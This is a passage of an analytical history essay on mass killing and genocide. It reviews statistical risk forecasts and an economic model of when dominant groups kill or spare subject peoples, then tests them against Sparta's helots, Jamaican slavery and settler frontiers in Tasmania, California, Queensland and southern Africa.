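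The full ranking is a fairer test than the top 15 alone. A common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen country where the event happened above a randomly chosen one where it didn't. Random guessing scores .50 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Goldsmith and Butcher's model scored .96 for genocides and politicides, .86 for the UN warnings and .81 for Genocide Watch's cases. It ranked countries by risk well but was much worse at identifying the few where killing would start.

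Goldsmith and Butcher also compared their list with forecasts that Harff and her colleague Ted Gurr had published for 2011, 2013 and 2015. By the yearly counts, 7 of the 57 entries on Harff and Gurr's lists received a UN warning in the forecast year, compared with 8 of the 45 on Goldsmith and Butcher's. The difference is not statistically significant, and Goldsmith and Butcher were judging their own work.

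Their next list, for 2016 to 2020, began with South Sudan, Sudan and Iraq. They wrote that if genocidal killing occurred in that period, chances were high that it would happen in one or more of the 15 countries listed. Myanmar (Burma) had been sixth on the earlier list but was not on the new one, and its army attacked the Rohingya during those years.

### The Early Warning Project

The best-known forecast today comes from the Early Warning Project, which ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing. Its approach grew out of *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014), which tested three models on data from 1960 to 2011. One approximated Harff's model, and another used only the predicted risks of civil war and of a coup, on the theory that rulers kill when they fear losing power. Both had an AUC in the high .70s. The third was a random forest, an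 algorithm that combines many decision trees. It wasn't based on a theory of mass killing, and its AUC was in the low .80s. Averaging the three models' predictions worked slightly better than using any one model.

The current version of the Early Warning Project's model is a logistic regression with predictors selected from more than 30 variables. Elastic-net regularisation shrinks the weight of predictors that add little and drops some of them, to avoid fitting noise in old data. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the project's assessment for 2025–26, lists the candidate variables, which include population, infant mortality, recent coups, deaths in battle, earlier mass killings, censorship, bans on political parties, and the share of the population that suffers discrimination. Trade openness is not among them, and Goldsmith and Butcher's model for 2016 to 2020 also leaves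 it out. These omissions are not evidence against trade openness as a predictor, but they mean that the newer forecasts do not confirm one of Harff's strongest findings.

The ten countries with the highest estimated risk of mass killing for 2025–26 are Burma, Chad, Sudan, India, Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Nigeria, Yemen and Guinea. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that India has an estimated 7.5 percent chance of a mass killing by the end of 2026, the highest of any country without one already in progress. By that estimate, the odds are still about 12 to 1 against one in India in that time.

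These are risks of a *new* episode, with a different killer or group of victims. Burma already had three state-led mass killings under way at the end of 2023, and its rank refers to a possible fourth. The rankings can therefore leave out major massacres that belong to an existing episode. The project dates the Rapid Support Forces' mass killing in Darfur from 2023, so the same militia's later massacres in El Fasher would count as a continuation rather than a new episode the model should have predicted.

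The Early Warning Project reported in 2024 that, in tests on years its model had not been trained on, about two out of three countries that went on to have a new mass killing were among the 30 ranked highest. That is nearly four times the share expected by chance, since 30 is 18 percent of the 168 countries assessed. But only about two countries a year have a new mass killing, so in a typical year at least 28 of the 30 do not. The ranks are also unstable. Small adjustments to the model moved South Sudan from 86th to 18th between two editions, although the country's data had hardly changed.

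The project cautions against treating its predictors as causes. For example, countries that have not accepted an optional protocol to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights are at higher risk, but this does not mean that accepting it would prevent a massacre. The same caution applies to Harff's factors, even though she chose them for theoretical reasons.

### Victims outside the data

All this work concerns rulers of recognised modern states, and Harff's and Hazlett's models apply only to states already in crisis. A government fighting for survival is an unusual dominant group in that it can easily kill unarmed civilians but does so because armed opponents might defeat it. The models are much less useful for understanding a conqueror whom nobody can threaten, and none of them measures how much stronger the killers were than their victims.

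Harff's study omits some of the weakest victims of the period. She leaves out the killings in Angola in 1961 and 1962 because Angola was then a Portuguese colony, and those in Equatorial Guinea in the 1970s because the country had fewer than 500,000 people. She also leaves out the Aché, an indigenous people of Paraguay whom private groups killed between 1962 and 1972, because she judged that the government was not complicit. Each exclusion is reasonable in a study of how states behave, but together they remove colonial subjects, very small nations and peoples killed by settlers acting on their own. The Early Warning Project leaves out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, as well as killing across borders.

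Harff cites the sociologist Helen Fein, who distinguished four kinds of genocide. Ideological genocides eliminate people whom a society's new rulers reject, and retributive ones punish a group for rebelling. Despotic genocides target peoples who resist colonial or imperial rule, and developmental ones target indigenous peoples who are in the way of settlement. Nearly all of Harff's cases are ideological or retributive, so her data include few of the kinds closest to the conquests that this history is mostly about.

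The finding on regime type is the most likely to mislead when applied to other periods. Harff notes that nineteenth-century Australia and the United States had democratic institutions for their white majorities, while ideologies that excluded indigenous peoples justified destroying them. California in the 1850s would have scored well on her scale of democracy, even though Native people could not vote and the settlers who wanted them gone could. Elections restrain a government from killing people who take part in them or whom the voters care about, but they do little to protect a weaker population outside those groups.

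The statistics support two of the suspected conditions fairly well, the threat that rulers face and their ideas about who belongs, and offer some indirect support for a third, pressure from outsiders. They don't test the demand for land or the value of labour, which may have mattered most on a frontier like California's. Neither Harff's model nor the Early Warning Project's list includes either factor, and models that include material gain, such as oil revenue, deal mainly with civil wars.

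## When the weaker group's labour is worth more than its removal

Slaveholders, landlords and tribute collectors have all had a reason to keep a subject people alive, because they profited from its labour. The best-developed economic model of this incentive is the one Esteban and colleagues published in its final form in 2015. The rulers in it care only about income and neither hate the weaker group nor fear its ideas. Killing leaves fewer people to claim a share of the country's wealth but also fewer workers, so in the model the danger is greatest where much of the wealth takes few workers to produce.

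### What killing gains and what it costs

The country has N people, of whom N_j belong to the ruling group. Each person produces β per period. The country also earns R from natural resources such as oil, however many people die. A war destroys an amount d. The discount factor δ is the weight people give to next period's income compared with this period's. Expulsion counts as killing here, because someone driven out of the country neither works there nor claims a share.

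Suppose there are 100 people, 70 of them in the ruling group, and each produces 1. Resources bring in 50, a war would destroy 20, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the rulers kill the other 30 people, they keep the whole income of 150 this period and have 120 in every later one, which is worth as much to them as 123 in every period. They would therefore pay the weaker group up to 27 per period rather than kill it. The 27 is what the 30 workers produce, multiplied by the discount factor. It includes none of the resource income, which the rulers would have anyway.

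The weaker group compares this offer with a revolt. Assume that its chance of winning equals its share of the population, 30 percent, and that whoever wins gets rid of the loser. If it won, it would take the 130 left after the war, and afterwards live on its own output of 30 plus the 50 from resources. This is worth as much as a steady 85, and a 30 percent chance of it is worth 25.5. Accepting 27 is better, so peace can hold. If resources brought in 60 instead of 50, a revolt would be worth 28.5. The rulers still couldn't credibly promise more than 27, so the two sides would fight.

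The balance tips at a resource income of 55. In general, peace can hold when R is below

R* = (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβN_j.

The table shows how this threshold changes with output per person. The last column assumes that resources bring in 50. It gives the largest guaranteed share that the rulers would respect, as a fraction of what the weaker group would get if income were split in proportion to population.

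| Output per person (β) | Most the rulers would pay the weaker group per period | Resource income below which peace can hold (R*) | Largest guarantee respected when R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 55 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When people produce a tenth as much, a much smaller resource income is enough to start a war. When they produce nothing, only the damage a war would do still keeps the peace, and this deters a revolt only if the prize is tiny.

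The relative size of the groups matters too. If the ruling group had 50 members instead of 70, with everything else as in the first row, R* would fall from 55 to 37. This fits the economists' prediction that mass killing is most likely in polarised countries, where two large groups make up the population. The calculation assumes everyone is equally productive. In the 2010 version of the paper, Esteban and colleagues note that if one group produced less per person, it would be the more likely victim.

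The formula also implies that labour protects people only from patient rulers. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, R* in the first row becomes −5, so peace can't hold even with no resource income. The winner of a war takes everyone's output for that period, and an impatient winner cares little that later output will be lower. In this example, higher productivity makes peace more secure only if δ is above about 0.59. Below that, productive neighbours are mainly targets for looting. A government that expects to fall within a year, or a settler who plans to make money quickly and go home, may well have a δ below that threshold.

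### Why a guaranteed share can be dangerous

A constitution or a foreign donor may require the rulers to give the weaker group a minimum share of the country's income. In the model, if a guarantee forces the rulers to pay more than they otherwise would, they respect it only while it stays below a fraction δβN/(βN + R) of an equal share. With β at 1 and R at 50, this limit is 60 percent. The weaker group is 30 percent of the population, so an equal share would be 45 of the 150, and 60 percent of that is the same 27 as before. If the guarantee is any higher, the rulers do better by killing the people it protects. When β is 0.1, the limit falls to 15 percent of an equal share.

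The model implies that if outsiders press a brutal government to treat a minority more fairly, but can't stop it from killing, the pressure can make killing profitable. Esteban and colleagues see the mass killing in Darfur as an example. Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, which would have given neglected regions a stronger claim to the oil revenue. Productivity remained very low, and it was increasingly clear that foreign governments would be slow to intervene. The account is plausible, but the economists chose the case because it fits, and a government afraid of losing a war might have armed the same militias even without oil.

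The exact numbers also depend on the assumption that rulers lose nothing by killing except the victims' labour. Even with no resource income, the model's rulers would reject a guarantee of more than 90 percent of an equal share, because killing would let them seize one period's output from their victims. Real massacres need soldiers and money, and they disrupt the economy well beyond the loss of the victims' work. The economist Roland Hodler estimated that Rwanda's output fell by 58 percent in 1994, the year of its genocide, and took 17 years to return to the level it would otherwise have reached. Any such expense or loss raises the guarantee that rulers will accept, though the Rwandan case also shows that some killers will act despite very large losses.

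In the 2010 version, which uses a somewhat different model, rulers who kill for income also do best by killing on a large scale or not at all. For example, suppose a government gets 50 from taxes and 50 from resources, and 30 of its 100 people belong to a minority whose members must each get at least 55 percent of an equal share. If it kills nobody, the majority keeps 83.5. If it kills ten of the minority, the majority keeps slightly less, about 83.4, because the government loses more in taxes than it saves in payments to the minority. If it kills all thirty, the majority keeps 85. As the population shrinks, each further death frees more of the resource income, while the tax lost per death stays the same.

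Foreign powers therefore don't need to be able to prevent every death. If they can credibly threaten to step in once a third of the minority is dead, these rulers gain nothing by starting to kill. In the model, this threat and the pressure for fair shares are separate policies, and the pressure is much safer when the threat is in place first.

### When the weaker group cannot revolt

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner assume that the weaker group has some claim on the country's income, either because it might win a revolt or because someone guarantees it a share. Many of the peoples in this history had no such chance or guarantee. The following extension, which is not in their paper, uses the same quantities for a group with no chance of winning.

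If the weaker group cannot revolt, the dominant group has to provide only what keeps it alive and working. This upkeep costs u per person, including food, guards, and any land the weaker group occupies that the dominant group could use for something else. Killing the group saves u per person but loses its output of β per person. Resource income is the same either way, so the dominant group gains from killing only if u is greater than β.

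Suppose 30 helpless people each produce 1 and cost 0.4 to keep. The dominant group gains 18 per period by letting them live, whether it has oil or not. If their output falls to 0.1 each, the group loses 9 per period by keeping them. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, avoiding that loss from the next period onwards is worth 81 now, so a dominant group that cared only about income would kill or expel them if doing so cost less than 81.

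Weakness removes one motive for killing a group, because the dominant group can keep the oil money without killing people who have no way of claiming it. But it also removes the weaker group's bargaining power. The 30 people who could threaten a revolt might hold out for as much as 27 per period, while the 30 who couldn't would get 12, their bare upkeep. If their work stops covering even that, the dominant group has no financial reason to spare them.

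Land is often the largest cost of keeping a weaker group, which is why the historian Patrick Wolfe contrasted enslaving people for their labour with removing them for their land. Only rulers who want income weigh the value of a group's labour against that cost. Nazi Germany, for example, murdered Jewish workers whose labour its war industries needed.

### Oil and mass killing since 1960

The model's clearest prediction is that resource wealth makes mass killing more likely. Esteban and colleagues tested this on countries between 1960 and 2007, and estimated the yearly risk of mass killing at 3.3 percent in a country without oil and 5.9 percent in one where oil makes up 75 percent of GDP. Both figures are far above the 0.5 percent of country-years in which a new genocide or politicide begins, presumably because they also count years when a mass killing was already under way.

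An increase from 3.3 to 5.9 percent is large, but hardly any economy depends on oil to that extent. Spread evenly, the increase is about a third of a percentage point for each tenth of GDP that comes from oil. Oil could also be a sign of something else about a country, such as a long history of bad government. Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil and Conflict*, found that the link between oil reserves and the outbreak of civil war disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time. Because companies don't know whether drilling will find oil, they also used the luck of exploration to test whether discoveries cause political violence, and found little sign that they do. They studied civil war, coups and similar events rather than mass killing, so their findings don't refute the model. But most mass killings happen during civil wars, so the findings make it harder to be confident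 that oil itself is the cause.

Polarisation also raises the risk of mass killing in the 2015 paper, as the model predicts. The effect of democracy is less clear. In an earlier set of regressions, Esteban and colleagues found that autocracy no longer predicted mass killing reliably once they accounted for killings continuing from one year to the next and for other differences between countries. Autocracy did not help predict mass killing in Hazlett's yearly model either. Their theory partly explains this, because a government that is just becoming democratic must promise its minorities more while it may still be able to kill them. The sociologist Michael Mann, drawing on historical cases, similarly argued that newly democratising regimes commit murderous ethnic cleansing more often than stable authoritarian ones do.

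The finding that countries with more trade have less mass killing supports the economists' model less than it seems to. The economists took the finding from Harff and included it among the established facts that inspired their model, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

A bigger problem is that none of these variables measures how much the dominant group would lose if the victims stopped working, which is what the theory is about. GDP per head averages the victims' output with everyone else's and includes the oil. Trade openness is even less relevant because it concerns dealings with foreigners. Polarisation measures how large the groups are, but not who farms the land or runs the railways. The regressions therefore offer some evidence that wealth which needs few workers is dangerous, but almost none on whether a particular people's usefulness protects it. Societies that openly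 lived off a subject population are more helpful for answering that question.

### Sparta's helots

Sparta's citizens trained for war and left farming to the helots, a subject people in Laconia and neighbouring Messenia. Sparta conquered Messenia in the eighth and seventh centuries BCE, and the Spartan poet Tyrtaeus described its people carrying half of all their produce to their masters, like donkeys under heavy loads. If Sparta had killed or expelled the Messenians, the empty land would have been of little use to its citizens, who instead lived off the Messenians' labour for about three centuries.

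The helots also had something like a guaranteed share. According to Plutarch, the Spartans fixed the rent in advance and banned anyone from charging more, so that helots could make a profit and would work willingly. Plutarch wrote centuries later and tended to admire early Sparta, so the rule may have been less firm than he believed. The geographer Strabo also reports that a holder could not sell helots abroad. Sparta depended on helots to raise the next generation of farmers, which gave it a reason to let them have families.

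The helots' usefulness didn't protect them from violence. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, says that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not be a religious offence. Young Spartans went into the countryside with daggers and murdered helots, choosing the strongest. Thucydides describes a more deliberate massacre, in which the Spartans invited the helots to name those who had fought best for Sparta and promised to free them. The Spartans picked about 2,000, who put on garlands and went round the temples in celebration. Soon afterwards the Spartans made them disappear, and nobody found out how each one died. Thucydides says the Spartans reasoned that the men with the spirit to claim freedom first would also be the first to rebel.

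Some historians doubt that this massacre happened. If it did, Sparta killed the helots it considered most dangerous, a small part of the helot population, and kept the rest at work. Herodotus says that 35,000 helots accompanied 5,000 Spartans to the battle of Plataea in 479 BCE. If his helot figure and the figure of 2,000 dead are both roughly right, the dead equalled about 6 percent of the helots Sparta could take on a single campaign.

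Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's model can't produce this pattern, because it treats the members of a group as identical. Its assumption that numbers decide revolts doesn't fit either. With seven helots for every Spartan, the helots would have had a seven in eight chance of winning, but the Spartans were full-time soldiers with allies, and they suppressed or contained every revolt for centuries. The extension to a helpless group comes closer if upkeep cost includes danger. An ordinary farmer produced much more than the cost of guarding him, but the danger posed by a proven soldier with followers might outweigh the value of what he grew.

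The helots revolted after an earthquake in the 460s BCE, and the rebels held out on Mount Ithome for years. Sparta finally let them leave the Peloponnese with their families instead of killing them or forcing them back to work. Most helots remained in servitude until the Theban general Epaminondas invaded and freed Messenia around 369 BCE. Sparta lost a large part of its income and was never a great power again, which suggests how valuable the helots' labour had been.

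### Jamaica, where workers were cheap to replace

The enslaved Africans of eighteenth-century Jamaica produced far more for their masters than the helots did, and the island was the richest colony in the British Empire for most of the century. Yet deaths among them exceeded births throughout the century. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, calculates that the island needed some 575,000 new workers during the century to increase its enslaved population by about 250,000. Without new arrivals, the population would have shrunk by 3.6 percent a year in the first quarter of the century, a rate that would have halved it in 19 years.

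Sheridan lists the causes as overwork, hunger, accidents, disease and brutal punishment. Planters could have reduced most of these, but raising a child on the island generally cost more than buying an adult from a ship, so they had little reason to spend money on keeping people healthy or on letting women have children. They preferred to buy young men because pregnancy and child care kept women out of the fields. In one large sample of cargoes, 62 percent of the captives were male.

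Some planters apparently calculated whether it was cheaper to keep slaves alive or to replace them. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who had become a clergyman and an opponent of the trade, recalled a conversation with a planter in Antigua in 1751. The planter said that careful calculations had compared giving slaves moderate work and enough food, so that they lived to old age, with wearing them out and buying new ones, and that the second had proved "much the cheaper". He added that on several estates in Antigua a slave seldom lived more than nine years. Newton was writing from memory 37 years later and wanted Parliament to end the trade, so his account is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it agrees with Sheridan's findings on relative costs in Jamaica.

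Made-up prices show how a planter might compare mild and harsh treatment. If a worker costs 54 and survives for 27 years under mild treatment, replacement costs 2 a year. If harsh treatment cuts this to 9 years, replacement costs 6 a year. Working people to death is then profitable if it extracts more than 4 a year in extra output. If the price of a worker rises to 216, it has to extract more than 16 a year. The cost of a replacement protects a worker from such an owner, however much the worker produces.

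Usefulness protects people much less when they can be replaced. The model assumes they cannot be, so killing them means losing their output β for good. Jamaica's planters could buy more workers from Africa, so each death cost them only the purchase price. Newton repeats a story, which he admits he could not verify, about a ship's mate who bought a woman with a baby about a year old. When the baby's crying kept him awake, he threw it into the sea, but he spared the mother because she was too valuable to kill.

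If enslaved people died because they were cheap to replace, their treatment should have improved when replacements became harder to get. Some evidence suggests that it did. *Home-grown Slaves* (Turner, 2011) describes how Jamaican planters tried to raise birth rates after abolitionists began to attack the slave trade in 1788, and changed the working lives of enslaved women to that end. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* (Ward, 2022) reports that some historians believe many owners favoured better living conditions after Britain ended the trade in 1807, because they wanted the enslaved population to grow.

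Higman (1986) reports in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* that the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. The decline was slower than before, though. Higman's estimates for Jamaica, 347,000 in 1810 and 319,000 in 1830, imply a loss of about 0.4 percent a year, compared with Sheridan's 2 percent for the last quarter of the eighteenth century.

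Higher replacement costs probably explain only part of this improvement. Sheridan's rate had already fallen from 3.5 percent in the second quarter of the eighteenth century to 2 percent in the last, while ships were bringing more captives than ever. He attributes the earlier fall partly to better food, housing and medical care, and partly to growing shares of women and island-born people. Barbados, where only 7 percent of enslaved people were African-born by 1817, was the one major sugar colony whose enslaved population did not decline after the trade ended. In the newer sugar colonies, planters had bought many of their workers as adults, and those workers were now growing old with too few children to replace them. Some of the decline after 1807 was therefore a delayed result of the years when buying people had been cheaper than raising them.

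## When settlers want the land and not the people

Jamaica's planters needed workers, whom they could buy from Africa, while the stock farmers who spread across Tasmania and northern California in the nineteenth century needed pasture where other people already lived. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, built a theory on this difference. Settler colonialism is colonisation in which newcomers stay and replace the existing society on its land. Wolfe argued that it tends to eliminate native societies because settlers want territory.

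Elimination in this sense is broader than genocide. Settlers can eliminate a people by massacring it, driving it away, dividing its common land into private plots, or taking its children and raising them as white. Wolfe called invasion "a structure not an event", meaning that the pressure to eliminate natives lasts as long as they have a claim to the land.

Slaveholders had the opposite interest. In the United States, every child born to an enslaved woman made her owner richer, while every native child was one more person in the settlers' way. Wolfe thought American rules about race served both interests. One African ancestor was enough to make a person black, but the government measured native ancestry in fractions, so the descendants of mixed marriages could stop counting as Indians. On the cotton frontier, settlers pursued both policies at once. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) quotes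 the historian Ronald Takaki on how the United States uprooted some 70,000 people from the Cherokee and four other nations, while hundreds of thousands of enslaved black people were taken to the region to work the soil.

Leaving a people on its land costs settlers the income they could earn from that land, so a rise in the price of wool in London can make it more expensive to spare a group on the other side of the world, even though nothing about the group has changed. But settlers can also reduce this cost by crowding the group onto a small reserve. Demand for land therefore predicts that a people will lose its territory, but not whether it will be left alive.

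### Ranchers and foragers

Adhikari asks why commercial stock farmers in particular destroyed hunter-gatherers so often, a narrower question than Wolfe's. Part of the answer is that stock farmers spread faster than crop growers, who tend to fence their fields, stay put and expand a little at a time. Cattle and sheep can walk to market, so ranchers could settle far from any port, and in dry years they moved further in search of grass. In Queensland in the early 1860s, the frontier advanced by as much as 300 kilometres a year. The herds fouled waterholes, trampled edible plants and displaced game, and settlers shot many of the wild animals that remained. Hungry bands then killed livestock to eat, and settlers retaliated with massacres.

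Adhikari finds that settlers destroyed foraging societies faster where world demand for the settlers' livestock products was greater. Subsistence herders such as the Khoikhoi had few places to sell animals and so had little reason to expand their herds across all the available land. They moved in slowly enough that foragers could often keep hunting or become their clients. Ranchers supplying British mills did not face the same limit on sales. In Tasmania and Victoria, which were important wool suppliers, Aboriginal societies collapsed within 15 years of the start of large-scale sheep farming. At the Cape, where the market was small, the destruction of the San took more than a century. The comparison is rough, since the colonies also differed in other ways, such as the number of settlers.

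Ranching needed few workers, and settlers often assumed that foragers could not learn the work. The ranchers' isolation and fear of raids made them quick to kill, and colonial governments were too weak to stop them. Settlers carried guns, formed their own militias and, once courts were established, had great influence over how they were run. Even governors who deplored the violence generally accepted the seizure of land.

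The foragers' way of life made the killing more destructive. A band seldom had more than eight or ten men of fighting age, and mounted settlers could surround its camp at night and attack at dawn. Forager women rarely had more than four children, so a band that lost several people recovered slowly, if at all. On some frontiers, settler men outnumbered settler women ten to one. Settler men abducted and raped native women and spread venereal diseases that left many of the women infertile.

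Adhikari thinks racism made the killing easier to justify but was not its main cause. He quotes almost identical excuses from three continents for killing children. Willem Barend, a citizen of one of the Griqua states in southern Africa, said San children grew up to be raiders. H. L. Hall, the California stock manager who recruited killers to hunt the Yuki, said a nit would make a louse. A Queensland farmer shot men as cattle killers, women because they gave birth to cattle killers, and children because they would become cattle killers. This is a security motive, but it only makes sense to someone who already believes a whole people are born thieves.

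### Tasmania

In *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910*, Madley (2004) found the same three phases among the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, the Yuki of California and the Herero of South West Africa. First, settlers invade, and the native people lose their livelihood and have no effective rights under settler law. Second, the native people attack settlers and livestock, and when the colony can't quickly defeat them, it turns to killing the whole people. Third, the government confines the survivors to camps or reservations, where many die of hunger, cold and disease. Because all three cases were genocides, they don't show how often an invasion stops at the first phase.

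The British settled Tasmania in 1803 as a penal colony. Food shipments often arrived spoiled, so the colonists lived largely on kangaroo, and by 1808 game was scarce near the settlements. Fighting remained local until large-scale sheep farming began in 1817. The table combines Madley's figures with a more recent estimate for 1835.

| Year | Sheep | White population | Aboriginal Tasmanians |
|---|---|---|---|
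| 1803 | — | First settlers arrive | 4,000–7,000 |
| 1816 | 54,600 | — | — |
| 1820 | — | 5,400 | — |
| 1824 | — | — | 1,500 |
| 1828 | 791,120 | 18,128 | — |
| 1835 | — | — | Between just over 100 and just under 300 |
| 1847 | — | — | 46 in the government's camp |

Tasmania's sheep flocks grew by about 25 percent a year between 1816 and 1828. By 1828 sheep outnumbered the Aboriginal population of 1824 by more than 500 to one. Farms and pasture covered nearly 30 percent of the island, including the best hunting grounds. The colony had convicts to herd its sheep and little need for Aboriginal men's labor, but settlers stole children to use as servants, and seal hunters enslaved women.

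Aboriginal Tasmanians began a guerrilla war in 1826. One of their leaders, Tongerlongter, explained that settlers had taken their country and violated their wives and daughters. In two years the Aboriginal fighters made more than 100 attacks and killed 42 Europeans, and in 1828 they attacked twice as often as the year before. The colony had 450 soldiers in the interior, but the soldiers had trained for European battles and could rarely catch them.

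In November 1828 the governor, George Arthur, declared martial law. He told settlers to use weapons only after other ways of driving Aboriginal people off had failed, but his proclamation made it legal to kill them until they were gone. Colonists shot ten people at Moulting Lagoon in January 1829 and five in the Eastern Marshes in March. From May, armed parties searched the countryside for others. Henry Melville, a journalist in the colony, wrote that martial law destroyed more than two thirds of the Aboriginal population within a year, though no census could have confirmed this.

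George Augustus Robinson, who negotiated with the survivors for the government, finished moving them to small islands in 1835. Madley writes that Robinson removed the last 300. *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* (Blackhawk, Kiernan and colleagues, 2023) puts the number living in exile that year at just over 100. Both figures could be roughly right if many people died during the removals, but 300 looks too high, because Madley also reports that three quarters of those removed had died by 1847, when 46 were left. That implies Robinson removed about 184.

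Most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians exiled to Flinders Island died there. The camp's surgeon warned in 1835 that the huts were cold and damp, the water was bad and the prisoners had too few clothes and blankets. They had to hunt to supplement their rations of salt meat and flour, and people too ill to hunt went without the extra food. The government changed almost nothing until it closed the camp in 1847. By then the settlers had the land and the few people left could not have threatened them, so demand for land and fear of attack don't explain these deaths. Decent food and shelter for so few would have cost very little, but officials did not care enough about keeping the prisoners alive to provide them.

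Sheep farming cannot explain the whole collapse either. On these estimates, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the population loss between 1803 and 1835 had happened by 1824, when the sheep boom was only seven years old and the war had not started. Disease, the abduction of women and unrecorded killings probably caused much of this earlier decline. Demand for pasture explains the destruction of the remaining 1,500 people better than it explains the earlier deaths.

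Historians have argued over whether the British meant to destroy the Aboriginal Tasmanians. In 2001, Henry Reynolds pointed to evidence that governors had humane intentions. Blackhawk and colleagues conclude that the British intentionally committed genocide but described their actions in the language of humanitarian policy. Several thousand people of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent are alive today.

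### California, Queensland and the Cape

California's gold rush brought nearly 250,000 settlers between 1849 and 1851, and in 1854 farmers and ranchers moved into the Yuki's valleys to help feed the newcomers. Adhikari puts the Yuki population before the invasion at 12,000, but this figure is uncertain, and Madley gives a range of 5,000 to 20,000. With 300 Yuki alive in 1864, the population had fallen by 94 percent if Madley's low estimate is right and by 98.5 percent if his high estimate is.

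The Yuki killed livestock and, in 1857 and 1858, four white men. In May 1859, settlers killed 240 Yuki in revenge for one stallion. One settler said in 1860 that expeditions killed 50 or 60 people on average and often went out two or three times a week. At that rate they would have killed 12,000 people within 15 to 28 months, so he was either exaggerating or describing the worst weeks.

The state then paid for more killing. In September 1859 Governor John Weller commissioned Walter Jarboe, whose men had already killed 62 Yuki that year. Over the next four months, by Jarboe's own count, they killed 283 warriors and sent 292 prisoners to the Round Valley reservation. The legislature set aside $9,347.39 for the expedition, or about $16 for each person killed or captured. In 1856 a San Francisco newspaper had called extermination "the quickest and cheapest remedy". Chirot and McCauley argue that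 the cost and danger of a war of annihilation restrain the strong, but here both were too low to do so.

Settlers did want some Yuki labour. California allowed them to indenture Indians from 1850 to 1863, and an official reported in 1857 that the Indians had very few children left and that most had "doubtless" been "stolen and sold". On the reservation, a farm worker's ration could be six ears of corn a day, and people who did not work got no food. In *California's Yuki Indians*, Madley (2008) argues that the Yuki catastrophe meets the United Nations' definition of genocide.

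Many more people died in Queensland. According to figures Adhikari cites, the Indigenous population was over 250,000 before colonisation and fell by more than 90 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century. The historians Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimated in 2014 that settlers and the Native Police, a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, killed about 65,000 Aboriginal people there. If these figures are right, killings caused at most 29 percent of the decline. But Evans and Ørsted-Jensen extrapolated from incomplete police records, so the true share could be quite different. Adhikari's later book, reviewed in World History Encyclopedia's *Destroying to Replace*, includes Queensland and California among four cases in which settlers committed genocide deliberately.

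At the Cape, Dutch-speaking farmers fought the San for nearly three decades from about 1770, and in 1777 the colonial government approved the eradication of the San. The British governed more mildly from 1798 and wanted to absorb the San into colonial society, but they did not stop farmers from taking San land, capturing San children for labour, and occasionally massacring San communities. By the end of the nineteenth century, the San way of life had disappeared from the colony.

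### Frontiers that turned out differently

Some of the ranchers who cleared people from the land were not European. The Griqua, a mainly Khoikhoi-speaking people north of the Cape Colony, turned to commercial ranching in the 1810s and 1820s, after British rule at the Cape opened new markets. By the 1850s their mounted militias had effectively cleared the San from the Transorangia region.

White ranchers could also live peacefully with foragers. In the Ghanzi district of what is now Botswana, Boer settlers of the late nineteenth century were too isolated to produce much for sale. They kept cattle, hunted and foraged, left large areas unfenced, and employed San as workers. San nannies brought up their children, and many farmers spoke San languages. Together, these cases support Adhikari's view that markets mattered more than race. They don't prove it, because Ghanzi was also dry and short of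 labour, and missionaries and colonial officials there took more interest in the San's welfare.

A need for workers protects a people only if the dominant group recognises the value of their labour. After the wars against the Herero and Nama ended in 1908, neighbouring German South West Africa badly needed labour, but officials and settlers adopted a policy of exterminating the San. They spared the Damara, another hunter-gatherer people, whom they considered born servants. Robert Gordon notes in the collection Adhikari edited that these reputations were reversed before colonisation, when people valued the San as guides and hunters and thought the Damara were marauders who deserved extermination. The Germans maintained that the San were useless, yet also captured them to work on farms and in copper mines.

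Wolfe describes a similar contradiction in Fiji. Colonists dismissed Fijians as irredeemable cannibals and brought in indentured workers from South Asia, yet Fijians shipped to Queensland turned out to be good plantation workers. He argues that people are hard to coerce in their own country, where an escaped worker can find help nearby. For the same reason, the founder of New Orleans wanted to exchange local Indians for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean.

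Fiji is also an exception to the pattern of dispossession. After Britain annexed the islands in 1874, Governor Arthur Gordon largely stopped the sale of Fijian land, and more than four fifths of the land still belongs to Fijian clans. Fijians survived even though sugar planters had little use for their labour, because the planters needed only part of the islands and were too few to override the governor.

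Treaties offered less protection on the Canadian prairies. The government negotiated them before selling land to settlers, and few Indians died in direct attacks. But hunters had wiped out the buffalo herds by the late 1880s, the reserves were unsuitable for farming, and officials refused to help when people began to starve. The Plains Indian population halved between 1870 and 1900.

In Indian Territory, on the Great Plains north of Texas, some native people profited by leasing reservation pasture to cattlemen. A lease lets the dominant group use land without removing its owners, but someone has to enforce it. Homesteaders later arrived in huge numbers, and the United States broke up the reservations into private holdings. Adhikari suspects that the cattlemen would soon have taken the land themselves.

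The Mapuche of southern Chile halted the Spanish conquest through their own military strength, and in 1641 Spain recognised the Biobío River as their border. They stayed independent for another two centuries. Chile's growing wheat exports then made their land more valuable, and Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883. The Mapuche lost most of their territory but survived as a people, and more than 1.7 million Chileans identified as Mapuche in the 2017 census.

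### Did settlers need native workers?

Critics of Wolfe argue that settlers depended on native labour more than his theory allows. Ann Curthoys, another contributor to Adhikari's collection, found that in the cattle country of Western Australia, where other workers were scarce, Aboriginal labour was "not merely useful but essential". Ranchers took land and used forced labour, but they had an interest in keeping their workers alive, which gave Aboriginal communities some chance of surviving. Stock farming had very different results in Tasmania, where convicts could do the work.

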